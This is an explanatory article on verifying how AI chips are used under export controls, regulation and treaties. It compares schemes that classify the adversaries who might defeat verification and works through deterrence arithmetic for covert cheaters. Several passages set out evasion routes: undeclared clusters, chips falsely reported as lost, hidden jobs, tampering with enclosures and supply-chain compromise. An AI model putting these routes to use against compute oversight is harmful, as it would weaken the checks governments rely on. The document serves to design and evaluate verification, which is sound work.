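# Classifying compute verification mechanisms by the adversaries they can resist

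## What is compute verification, and who might try to defeat it?

Compute verification means checking how the owners of specialised AI chips use their computing power ("compute"), where the chips are and who holds them, even when an owner has reason to deceive the checker. Governments want such checks for several purposes. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and its regulators want to know whether permitted buyers still have the chips they bought. Some regulations attach duties to the amount of computation behind a model, as the European Union's AI Act does above 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK had relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to confirm them. The most demanding purpose is a treaty in which two rival states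 agree to hold back a dangerous kind of AI development, because neither is likely to hold back if it cannot tell whether the other is doing so too.

### Why chips are easier to track than data or algorithms

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. NVIDIA's H100 is the usual reference model, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of chips working together for months, so they install them in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between machines. Epoch AI, a research group that maps these sites from satellite images and permits, measures their computing power in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the peak performance of one H100. In late November 2026, the largest site by computing power was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.1 million units, and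 the largest by electrical capacity was Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost of such sites at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

Building an AI system takes data and algorithms as well as chips, but anyone who has a copy of the data or algorithms can duplicate it and send it abroad in moments. Chips are physical objects, so one party can keep them from another. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that the supply depends on very few companies: TSMC in fabrication, Nvidia in design, and ASML and a handful of others in manufacturing equipment. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them need not affect phones or cars. Ansari sums up the case with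 three properties of compute: it is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and power; excludable, because sellers can refuse to sell; and quantifiable, because one can count operations. Electricity can be counted too, but it has far too many other uses to be tracked instead of compute.

The case for verifying compute has limits. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that chips are becoming more plentiful and algorithms more efficient, so a given capability needs less hardware every year. They therefore expect verification to oversee the most advanced systems for a time, but doubt that it could keep any fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. The boundary of "AI chips" is also unclear, because the most powerful consumer graphics cards come close to the specialised products.

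### A prover, a verifier and one cluster

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a large model without first running certain safety tests. State A declares a cluster of 20,000 chips and says that over 90 days the cluster did nothing except train one model, which passed the tests, and answer customers' queries with an older, approved model. State A is the prover, the party that makes the claim and whose chips are checked. State B, or an international body acting for both states, is the verifier, the party that checks the claim. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state is both prover and verifier. Within one country, the prover would be a company and the verifier a regulator.

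State A cannot simply hand over its records, because they contain its model, training data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) propose similar solutions. The verifier first receives a short digital fingerprint of each record, which reveals none of the record's contents but prevents the prover from swapping the record later. The verifier can then pick records at random, and the prover must open them inside a secured computing environment that releases only an agreed result, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".

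Baker and colleagues build their account of verification around several ways State A's claim could be false. State A may have misdescribed the declared work. The model that came out of the cluster may not be the one State A named, or it may be the named model but still break the rules. Checking declared use covers both possibilities. One method is re-execution, in which the verifier has a sample of the work rerun to see whether it produces the recorded result.

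A second deception is to run a hidden job alongside declared jobs that are entirely genuine. To find this undeclared use of known chips, the verifier has to compare the computing time available with the time the declared jobs would plausibly need. The cluster in the example had 1.8 million chip-days available. If the two declared jobs plausibly account for 1.5 million, the remaining 300,000 would be enough to keep more than 3,300 chips busy for the whole period. Baker and colleagues treat thousands of chips over several months as the scale at which AI work deserves oversight, so a gap of that size would matter. However, idle time and inefficient software also leave gaps, so the verifier has to know how large a gap they could explain.

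State A might also own another cluster that it never declared. Equipment at the declared site does little to help find hidden chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, explicitly excludes undeclared hardware from its scope. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show what a known facility does but struggles to prove that no other facility exists. Very large sites are easier to find because their cooling equipment is visible from above. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, its public map covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. The rest is not necessarily hidden, but nobody can rule out a secret site from that map alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the temptation for a state to report some chips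 as missing while moving them to a secret data centre. If nobody is also making chips in secret, good production records limit how many a state could hide, because the more of the finite stock the verifier can account for, the less is left for secret use.

A cheater needs only one of these routes. Suppose a verifier would catch a false declaration or an unreported job nine times in ten, but a hidden cluster only three times in ten. A rational cheater would build the hidden cluster, so the whole arrangement would catch cheating only about three times in ten. Baker and colleagues judge proposals by this weakest-link rule. The rule is approximate, because a hidden site may cost too much to justify the lower risk, and a prover could also spread a violation over several routes, keeping each part below the threshold.

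### Where the mechanisms sit

Ansari counts 20 hardware-level mechanisms, and other papers add mechanisms that rely on staff and spies. Sorting them by location is useful because a mechanism's location largely determines who can reach it.

- On the chip, built-in functions can record what the processor runs, report it, or refuse to run it.
- Attached to the chip, network taps copy or fingerprint the data passing between machines, and sensors measure signals such as power draw.
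- In the facility, inspectors, cameras, seals and electricity meters show which machines are present and roughly how hard they are working.
- In company records, billing data, customer identity checks and chip registries show who bought or rented computing power, and how much.
- Among people, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence services may reveal what the equipment misses.

Baker and colleagues assemble on-chip, attached and human mechanisms into six "layers", each meant to cover every verification task by itself.

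Many proposals build on three on-chip functions: secure boot, trusted execution environments and remote attestation. With secure boot, the chip loads its basic software at start-up only if that software carries a valid signature from an approved party, usually the manufacturer. This software governs what the chip does afterwards. If the approved version keeps a log of activity, the owner cannot quietly switch the log off, because the chip will not start with any other version. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and even from the machine's owner. Remote attestation is a signed report from the chip that lets a distant party check the chip's identity and software.

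The H100 already combines the three. NVIDIA fuses secret keys into each chip at manufacture, and secure boot checks the firmware when the chip starts. The chip then issues a signed set of measurements, which other software compares with expected values. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used technology of this kind in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. However, a valid signature shows only that a particular chip issued the report. If someone has corrupted the information going into the protected part, the chip will still sign the resulting false statement.

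### When the owner is the attacker

Companies have long used these functions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mentions iPhones that block unauthorised applications, Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres, and the hardware module that many multiplayer games use to combat cheating.

The track record of commercial chip security is a poor guide to compute verification, because most of it was designed for a different threat. O'Gara and colleagues write that chip security has historically protected users against outsiders who want to steal their secrets or take over their machines. In compute verification, the user may be the attacker. Some commercial products face part of this problem, such as phones and games that restrict their own owners, and trusted execution environments, which can protect a cloud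 customer's data from the company that runs the servers. But much less is at stake when someone cheats at a game than when a state defeats a treaty mechanism, since the state may gain a military advantage and will spend accordingly. CNAS notes that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

A chip's owner can tamper with it behind their own guards for as long as the work takes, while an outside thief has to get in and out unnoticed. Cankaya points out that attackers can also rehearse in secret on replicas before they touch a monitored machine. Existing protections may not transfer easily to AI chips. Much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and small controllers that use very little power, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and any protective enclosure has to let that heat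 out without giving attackers a way in.

In this field, an "adversary" is anyone who tries to defeat a verification mechanism, not necessarily a hostile state. It can be a company avoiding a reporting rule or a smuggler reselling chips. Under a treaty it can be a government, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a case in which hundreds of specialists work on evasion, perhaps in a country that also helped design the verification equipment. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover government colludes with all its domestic companies and the verifier tries to steal the prover's secrets. CNAS classifies settings as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, according to how much an attacker will spend and how much it wants to avoid discovery.

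Because the owner has physical access, designers use several kinds of protection, which are easy to confuse. The table below follows the definitions of O'Gara and colleagues but uses the more common term "tamper-responsive" where they write "tamper-respondent".

| Term | Meaning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Does not prevent interference, but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply | Someone has to inspect |
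| Tamper-resistant | Raises the cost of interference beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, but not all | The attacker's budget |
| Tamper-responsive | Reacts to interference, for example by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure | Detecting the interference, with few false alarms |
| Tamper-proof | Makes interference impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker | A correct judgement of who the relevant attackers are |

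Two of these definitions mention the attacker, so whether a device meets them depends partly on who is attacking it. The same enclosure could be tamper-proof against smugglers but only tamper-resistant against a state with a chip laboratory. A claim that a mechanism is "secure" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the adversary.

The categories also overlap, and each has drawbacks. CNAS considers tamper-evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step for AI chips, but only where inspectors can visit periodically. Tamper-responsive designs work without a visit, but they occasionally raise false alarms. If each chip raised one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day, and an owner whose chips erased their keys that often would not tolerate it for long.

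### Detecting a breach and stopping one

Verification detects a breach, while enforcement prevents or punishes it. Nuclear non-proliferation separates the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states do with nuclear material and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Similarly, a network tap can supply evidence that State A ran a forbidden job, but it cannot interrupt the job or impose sanctions.

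Some on-chip proposals go beyond verification by letting an outside party restrict a chip's operation. One example is an operating licence, a signed digital permission that a chip must keep renewing to work at full capacity. The issuer can decline to renew it if the owner refuses an inspection or the regulator learns that the chip has been smuggled. Ansari considers this power over other people's hardware a larger obstacle than the engineering, since many states would not accept another government's control over their chips.

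A refusal to cooperate can count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state blocks them, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule. But evidence changes behaviour only when the prover has something to lose from it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes this point about actors who hide their chips or take them out of the country, then refuse verification. A smuggler has little to fear from a report that the chips are missing, but would lose a good deal if the chips stopped working.

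## How have the adversaries been classified?

The same evidence can restrain one adversary but not another, so designers of verification mechanisms start from a threat model, which describes what an adversary wants, can do, can access and is willing to risk. Writing a new threat model for every company, reseller and state would be slow, so several authors have sorted adversaries into a few standard types. The older schemes come from bank hardware, product certification and cybersecurity. Four newer ones cover AI chips or the companies that use them.

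### Scales of skill and money

IBM published a scale of attackers when it launched the 4753, a hardened processor for protecting encryption keys. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes its three classes. Class 1 attackers, "clever outsiders", are intelligent but know little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. Class 2, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialist training, good tools and potential access to most of the system. Class 3, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists and buy the most advanced equipment. The classes are based on skill, knowledge and equipment, and manufacturers could match products to them. An ordinary small controller was meant to resist Class 1, the early 4753 Class 2, and its successor, the 4758, Class 3.

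Anderson finds the scheme a little dated, because skill and equipment no longer go together. Clever outsiders now rent machines that only funded organisations used to own, and the funded organisations include commercial competitors and university teams as well as national laboratories. His own group attacked the 4758 from 2000 to 2005. They never defeated its hardware, but they found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could have used those flaws to obtain PINs or keys. A product can therefore deserve its rating against funded organisations and still fail against someone with far fewer resources who attacks it in a different way.

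The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, rates attacks rather than attackers. An evaluator assigns points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment an attack needs, and for the access to the product it requires, including the number of samples. The total is the "attack potential", which falls into a band such as "basic", "moderate" or "high". This method works better than rating attackers when laboratories can be rented, because an attack that needs a laboratory gets the same points whoever carries it out. However, the points do not reflect what the attacker could lose if the attack is detected.

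RAND, a US research organisation, developed its scale for a different crime, the theft of an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), based on their funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of research techniques. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

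| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
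| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, with state support | Years | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, so they give little indication of how often an organisation can attempt one. The most capable states can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. RAND also points out that states reuse tools from earlier operations, so a further attack costs them much less than its full price.

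The scale needs adjusting for compute verification. RAND's outside attackers start with no access to the target organisation, whereas the owner of a monitored chip already has the chip in the building. A thief also needs only one copy of the weights, while an owner who wants to escape a limit on large training runs may have to tamper with thousands of chips, and an inspector could find any one of the tampered-with chips.

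### Sorting by fear of discovery

The CNAS report adds fear of discovery as a criterion and distinguishes three "contexts" in which a mechanism might operate. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very significant resources and do not care whether they are discovered. O'Gara and colleagues adopt these definitions unchanged in their survey of mechanisms.

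A manufacturer may sell the same chip into several contexts. CNAS recommends that the US Department of Commerce analyse the likely attackers in each export context, then grant export licences for particular destinations according to the chip's security features. It suggests first using a firmware-based operating licence as an extra precaution on exports that officials already plan to allow. Tamper-evident chips would come next, followed by work towards tamper-proof chips that need fewer inspections.

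That sequence fits the contexts reasonably well. Evidence of tampering can deter only attackers who want to avoid being caught, and only if someone inspects the hardware. Against an openly adversarial owner, the hardware has to withstand the attack or react to it without waiting for an inspector.

The other scheme based on fear of discovery classifies adversaries of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed addition to AI chips. In a flexHEG, a processor that outsiders can audit checks what the chip is doing, and a secure enclosure protects the equipment from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes who would attack the device in each of four uses. It distinguishes covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to stay undetected, from overt adversaries, who do not mind being seen to break the rules.

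Under **domestic oversight**, the adversary is an AI developer acting covertly. It either runs its own data centres or rents chips from a cloud provider, in which case it has no physical access to them. Every employee who joins the plot is a potential whistleblower, so the developer would probably confine it to a few trusted people. If inspectors make random visits, the developer would also have to make its tampering hard to notice or limit it to the few chips it could plausibly report as lost. It would prefer software flaws that look like accidents and rules vague enough to exploit.

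The closest precedent in the flexHEG report is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. The case shows that a commercial conspiracy can involve more than a handful of people. It does not establish an upper limit, because larger conspiracies may have gone undiscovered.

In **treaty verification**, the adversary is a state. The flexHEG report treats the state as covert because once a state openly breaks a treaty, there is nothing left to verify. Secret operations are part of a state's ordinary security work, so it could assign far more specialists than a company would risk involving. If the state helped build the monitoring equipment, it could also have left subtle weaknesses in it, which the report concedes may be very difficult to protect against with confidence.

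**Treaty enforcement** uses the device to hold a state to its promises about the future, for example by preventing chips from running a forbidden job. The state may be a covert or an overt adversary. If it breaks the treaty openly, it no longer has to keep its effort to defeat the device small, and the report considers a case in which thousands of technical experts look for a weakness. A flaw in the device's logic might then work on every chip the state owns. If the flaw is in the enclosure, the state might organise a programme to disable the protection chip by chip.

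The last use is **protection from outside theft**. The owner now wants the protection to work, and the adversary is an outsider or a rogue employee who wants to steal the model. Breaking into a single chip may be enough.

Verification and enforcement require different hardware. According to the flexHEG report, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification if nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. For enforcement, the enclosure also has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get around the rules. The hardware needed against a state therefore depends on whether the state still cares about being caught, even if its laboratories and budget stay the same.

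### Sorting by type of actor

Ansari sorts adversaries into tiers by who they are. Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting requirements. Ansari expects them to exploit weak software and loosely written checks, and seldom to attack the hardware itself. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle counter these exploits. Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions. They can use commercially available equipment to attack the hardware, but only selectively. Tier 3 consists of states with specialised semiconductor laboratories.

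The goal of the defences that Ansari recommends changes with the tier. Against Tiers 1 and 2, a mechanism should make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against Tier 3, Ansari no longer aims to outspend the attacker, but to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, which inspectors could find on the chip or through inconsistencies in a chip registry. This approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. It makes sense for a state that values its treaty partners' trust, but offers much less against a state that has decided to leave the treaty, and Tier 3 includes both.

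Ansari and the flexHEG report also differ on how many chips a state could alter. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to alter thousands individually, and worries more about a supply-chain attack that compromises an entire production run at once. The flexHEG report leaves open whether a state could attack chips at scale, saying that this depends on the success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and cost per chip.

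If altering one chip occupied one specialised workstation for a day and always succeeded, a state with 100 workstations could alter 10,000 chips in 100 days. If each chip took a month, the same programme would last more than eight years. Secrecy also affects the result, because a covert state has to hide the workstations, the staff and the absence of the chips from their racks, while an overt state can buy more equipment. Ansari's judgement is therefore more convincing for a state that cheats in secret than for one that cheats openly.

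### Grading the audit instead of the attacker

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company can justify. The audit covers the whole company, including its models, decision-making and computing hardware. Each level specifies how long the auditors work, what they may see and which kinds of error or deception they could still miss. The scheme borrows from financial auditing, where finding an honest mistake and finding fraud are different tasks.

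At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks testing one AI system through its normal interface and reading a limited set of documents. The team can find obvious dangers and glaring gaps in safety policies, but it largely takes the company's statements at face value, so it would miss an undeclared training run. An AAL-2 audit lasts for months and includes staff interviews, samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power. Auditors can repeat some of the company's own tests and catch negligence or selective reporting. They still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that nobody is deceiving them.

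AAL-3 is a commitment of several years that gives auditors access to all models and authority to examine any decision. They should detect most concealment, including large undeclared training runs, as long as the company's computing power can be fully accounted for. Detection also depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. The proposal accepts that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

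AAL-4 is for that sceptical party. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it "treaty-grade" and proposes it for uses such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China. Several independent teams would carry out unannounced inspections, check signed reports from the hardware, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers would receive rewards for revealing unaccounted-for computing power. The result should be reliable even against well-funded adversaries who exploit every opportunity to cheat, although a completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

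*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. RAND's top category of operation has a budget of up to $1 billion. The comparison is loose, because an attacker who has to hide gets less for its money and an auditor can reuse tools across companies. Still, it suggests that auditors could not achieve AAL-4 on their own budget and would need support from secure hardware and intelligence agencies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, written in January 2026, describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but says AAL-4 might become possible in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon.

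The levels grade audits, but each also implies an assumption about the company being audited. AAL-1 suits a company that is honest but may be mistaken, and AAL-2 suits one that may be careless. AAL-3 allows for a company that hides things, and AAL-4 allows for one that hides them with great skill and money. A verifier can therefore decide how much deception is plausible and then choose the audit to match.

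### What the schemes measure

The table compares all the schemes except the Common Criteria, which scores individual attacks. "Not considered" means the published categories do not depend on the factor, even if the same work discusses it elsewhere.

| Scheme | Resources | Physical access | Fear of exposure | Number of chips to alter | Influence over the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's classes | Skill, equipment and funding | Class 2 may reach most of the system | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered |
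| RAND's levels | From one person with $1,000 to 1,000 people with $1 billion | None at the start, except for insiders | Not considered | Not considered, since one copy of the weights is enough | Not considered |
| CNAS contexts | From little spending to very significant spending | Not considered | From very averse to indifferent | Not considered | Not considered |
| FlexHEG scenarios | From a few trusted employees to thousands of experts | The owner usually has it, but an outside thief has to gain it | Covert at home and in verification, possibly overt in enforcement | From one chip, for theft, to millions | States may take part in design and manufacture |
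| Ansari's tiers | From ordinary companies to states with chip laboratories | The adversary holds the chip | Not considered, but the standard for Tier 3 depends on it | Few, because individual attacks do not scale | The main danger from states |
| AI Assurance Levels | Only AAL-4 allows for highly resourced cheats | The company has it, and auditors gain more at each level | AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume no active deception | Not considered | AAL-3 cannot detect a compromise, while AAL-4 tests samples |

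The flexHEG scenarios are the only scheme that addresses all five factors. This is possible because the scenarios are not ranked, since protection from outside theft and treaty enforcement are not levels on the same scale. The scenarios cover only the uses that the designers of one device had in mind, so they leave out some adversaries.

### A smuggler, a company and a state

Three example adversaries, a smuggler, a company and a state, show how the schemes work in practice. The smuggler is a small trading firm that buys a few hundred export-controlled chips through a front company and resells them abroad to a buyer who could not legally obtain them. The company is a large AI developer that must report its biggest training runs under domestic law and wants to leave one out. The state has signed a treaty limiting such runs and wants to carry one out in secret. Most of the classifications below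 are inferred from the schemes' definitions, because no scheme names all three adversaries.

| Scheme | Smuggler | AI company | State party to a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's classes | Class 1, unless it hires specialists | Class 3 | Class 3 |
| RAND's levels | OC2 or OC3 | About OC3 in staff, with money for more | OC4 or OC5 |
| CNAS contexts | Minimally adversarial before the chips leave, no clear place afterwards | Minimally or covertly adversarial | Covertly adversarial |
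| FlexHEG scenarios | No clear place | Domestic oversight | Treaty verification, or enforcement if the device can restrict the chips |
| Ansari's tiers | Tier 1, or Tier 2 if well funded and based abroad | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |
| AI Assurance Levels | No place, because it does not submit to audits | AAL-1 to AAL-4, depending on the deception the auditor expects | AAL-4 |

The **smuggler** fits worst, although smugglers are already diverting export-controlled chips. Before the sale, the firm has every reason to hide what it is doing. Once the chips are abroad and out of the inspectors' reach, it may lose little more than a front company if it is discovered. The smuggler then has a small budget and little fear of exposure. No CNAS context covers this combination, because in those contexts attackers who spend more also care less about discovery. The flexHEG scenario of domestic oversight comes close,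 but its adversary is a developer with a business and a reputation to protect in the verifier's own country.

Responsibility is also split among several parties. The trading firm may never touch the chips' security features, while the final customer, who needs the chips to work, may pay for an attack on those features. If that customer is a foreign military laboratory, the attack has a state's resources behind it, and a verifier that plans only for the smuggler's budget has misclassified the adversary.

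A ranking by type of actor need not follow wealth. Ansari places commercial actors below well-resourced non-state groups, yet O'Gara and colleagues note that each leading AI developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its work. Such a company could easily pay for an OC4 operation, but it lacks a state's legal cover and the ability to involve hundreds of employees without one of them talking. Its low place in Ansari's order makes sense only if the law and the threat of exposure hold it back. In a country where the authorities ignored or encouraged the violation, the same company would belong much higher.

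Ansari expects companies to attack software and reporting rules, while the flexHEG report also expects limited physical tampering with a strategic subset of chips. The two views are compatible if companies try the easiest method first. Once better software blocks the easier attacks, physical tampering with a few chips becomes relatively more attractive, and a regulator that relied only on Ansari's description could be unprepared for it.

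The schemes disagree most clearly about the state. Ansari puts a rich state that fears exposure in the top tier, Tier 3, but CNAS puts it only in the middle context, the covert one. Ansari looks mainly at what the state can do, while CNAS gives more weight to what it is willing to be seen doing. Their advice is still similar, since both favour tamper-evident hardware together with inspections. The disagreement becomes serious when the state stops caring about exposure. CNAS then moves it to the open context, and the flexHEG scheme reclassifies it from a covert to an overt adversary. Ansari keeps it in Tier 3 and still recommends tamper-evidence, although the state now cares far less about leaving evidence.

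### Can one ranking capture all this?

A single scale has practical advantages. RAND argues that AI companies and policymakers need some notion of increasingly capable attackers to decide how much more security a more dangerous model requires. RAND defines its levels cumulatively, so each includes the capabilities of the levels below it, and a defence that stops an OC4 operation should also stop an OC2 operation. This gives an organisation a clear order in which to improve its security, and a regulator can refer to a level without describing every possible attacker.

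RAND's categories are imprecise in places, even for the problem they were designed for. OC3 contains both criminal groups attacking from outside and insiders with valuable access but few resources. RAND grouped them because defending against either requires a similar investment, while accepting that the necessary measures only partly overlap. An organisation could therefore spend the right amount and still be protected against only one of them. An attacker's money and skill also predict success poorly when the defender's staff make mistakes. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about the theft of research techniques, the experts judged several methods feasible even for OC1, mainly because of such mistakes.

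RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 could achieve than about OC4 and OC5, the top two levels. Many of the most advanced operations never become public, so known cases tend to understate what states can do. This uncertainty matters because treaty verification depends on OC4 and OC5. A verifier can be fairly sure that a state belongs at the top of the scale without knowing what it could do to a particular enclosure or sensor.

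Classifying adversaries is harder in compute verification because they cannot all be ranked on a single scale. One adversary is clearly more dangerous than another only if it is at least as dangerous in every relevant respect. An overt state with chip laboratories is more dangerous than a covert state with the same laboratories. But a covert state and a smuggler cannot be ranked this way, since the state has far greater resources and the smuggler is much less afraid of being reported. A tamper-evident seal might restrain the state, which would lose the treaty if an inspector found the seal broken. The smuggler could break the same seal in a country that the inspector will never visit. A mechanism can therefore work against the "higher" adversary and fail against the "lower" one, which a cumulative scale does not allow.

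The number of chips an adversary must compromise causes a similar problem. Stealing a model may require compromising one device, while escaping a licensing system may require compromising thousands. An attack that takes a month per chip is therefore a serious threat when the goal is theft but may be irrelevant when the goal is to escape licensing, whoever carries it out. Influence over the supply chain is a separate factor, since a state with modest laboratories that helps manufacture the verification equipment may be more dangerous than a richer state that has to buy it.

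Describing an adversary by all five factors would solve this, but even three grades per factor would produce 243 combinations, too many for a regulator to plan for or a laboratory to test. Many are also unlikely, such as a hobbyist with influence over a chip factory. Named scenarios are a reasonable compromise because each describes a combination that could plausibly occur. The flexHEG scenarios would need at least one addition, for a smuggler or foreign buyer who holds the chips where inspectors can't reach them.

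Such scenarios would also need revising when circumstances change. An adversary needs years to build laboratories, but it can stop fearing exposure within a day, when its government decides to leave a treaty or a shipment crosses a border. A verifier that classifies a state as covert is therefore predicting that state's political choices as well as estimating its technical ability.

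## How much security is enough if a cheater fears being caught?

The covert adversary comes from secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result, such as the outcome of an election, without revealing their inputs. Designers used to plan for either a semi-honest adversary, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, or a malicious one, which breaks the protocol whenever that helps it, whatever the consequences. Protocols for semi-honest adversaries were fast but gave little protection, while protocols for malicious ones were too slow for most practical uses.

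In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced an adversary between the semi-honest and malicious types, which will cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They argue that this describes many companies and governments, which cannot tolerate the embarrassment of exposure but may risk it if the gain is large enough.

The deterrence factor, written ε, measures protection as the guaranteed minimum chance that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. The chance is per attempt because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can be caught only in that run. With a factor of 1/2, up to half of all attempts may succeed, and a successful cheater may learn the other parties' secrets. The guarantee holds against every adversary, including a reckless one, but whether a 50% risk of detection deters anyone depends on what the cheater stands to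 gain and lose.

Tolerating some risk saves a lot of work. In Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol, one party prepares several copies of an encrypted calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies give a deterrence factor of 1/2 and ten give about 9/10, though the work of protecting each input increases similarly. By the same formula, a factor of 99/100 would take about 100 copies.

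Cankaya applies this reasoning to AI compute. Even rival states with the world's best hackers would want to hide their violations of a treaty they both still value. A covert attacker cannot keep trying methods until one works, as an attacker who does not mind exposure can, because a single visible failure would expose it. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk, without having to make every forbidden job physically impossible.

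### When does cheating stop paying?

Let G be what a cheater gains if nobody notices, compared with behaving honestly. Let L be what it loses if the verifier detects the cheating, and p the chance of detection. On average, cheating brings in (1 − p)G and costs pL, so it does not pay when

pL > (1 − p)G,

which is the same as p > G/(G + L). Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, derive an equivalent condition. The middle column of the table shows what it requires.

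| Chance of detection | Loss needed if detection cancels the gain | Loss needed if the cheater keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times the gain | 20 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3 times | 4 times |
| 50% | Equal to the gain | 2 times |
| 90% | 0.11 times | 1.11 times |

The right-hand column is for cheaters who keep their gains even when caught. Aumann and Lindell remark that the law deters bank robbers less if it lets them keep the money. Their strictest definition therefore requires that a detected cheater learns nothing. Compute verification often cannot ensure this, because a state caught after a secret training run still has the model. The cheater then collects G either way, and the condition becomes pL > G. This barely changes the loss needed to deter cheating when detection rates are low, but multiplies it by ten when the rate is 90%.

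As L approaches zero, the required chance of detection approaches 100%. If the loss from exposure is a tenth of the gain, the verifier has to detect more than 91% of attempts, and if it is a hundredth, more than 99%. At zero, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. More inspections cannot solve this, so the verifier has to raise L or physically prevent the violation.

A verifier can raise L by producing evidence that other people will believe. Asharov and Orlandi describe a citizen who catches a powerful company cheating but has nothing to show a judge. Their protocol gives the honest party a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check. The certificate reveals none of the honest party's secrets, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. For example, a state might lose only as much as it hoped to gain if it were caught privately, but nine times as much if the cheating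 were proved publicly. The verifier would then need a detection rate above 50% without public proof, but only above 10% with it.

Somebody also has to act on the evidence, for example by blocking further chip sales, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much detection a treaty might need. In the example, two states have agreed to pause AI development, and each values the pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. The only penalty for cheating is that the other state resumes the race if it detects it. G is therefore 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) and L is 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0), so a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter. These values are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides two of the inputs behind them, how much a state values survival and how much it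 values strategic control.

A state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either state in the example would agree to. Deterrence takes much less monitoring than prevention, but it leaves the verifier very vulnerable to cheating if it has misjudged what the other side wants.

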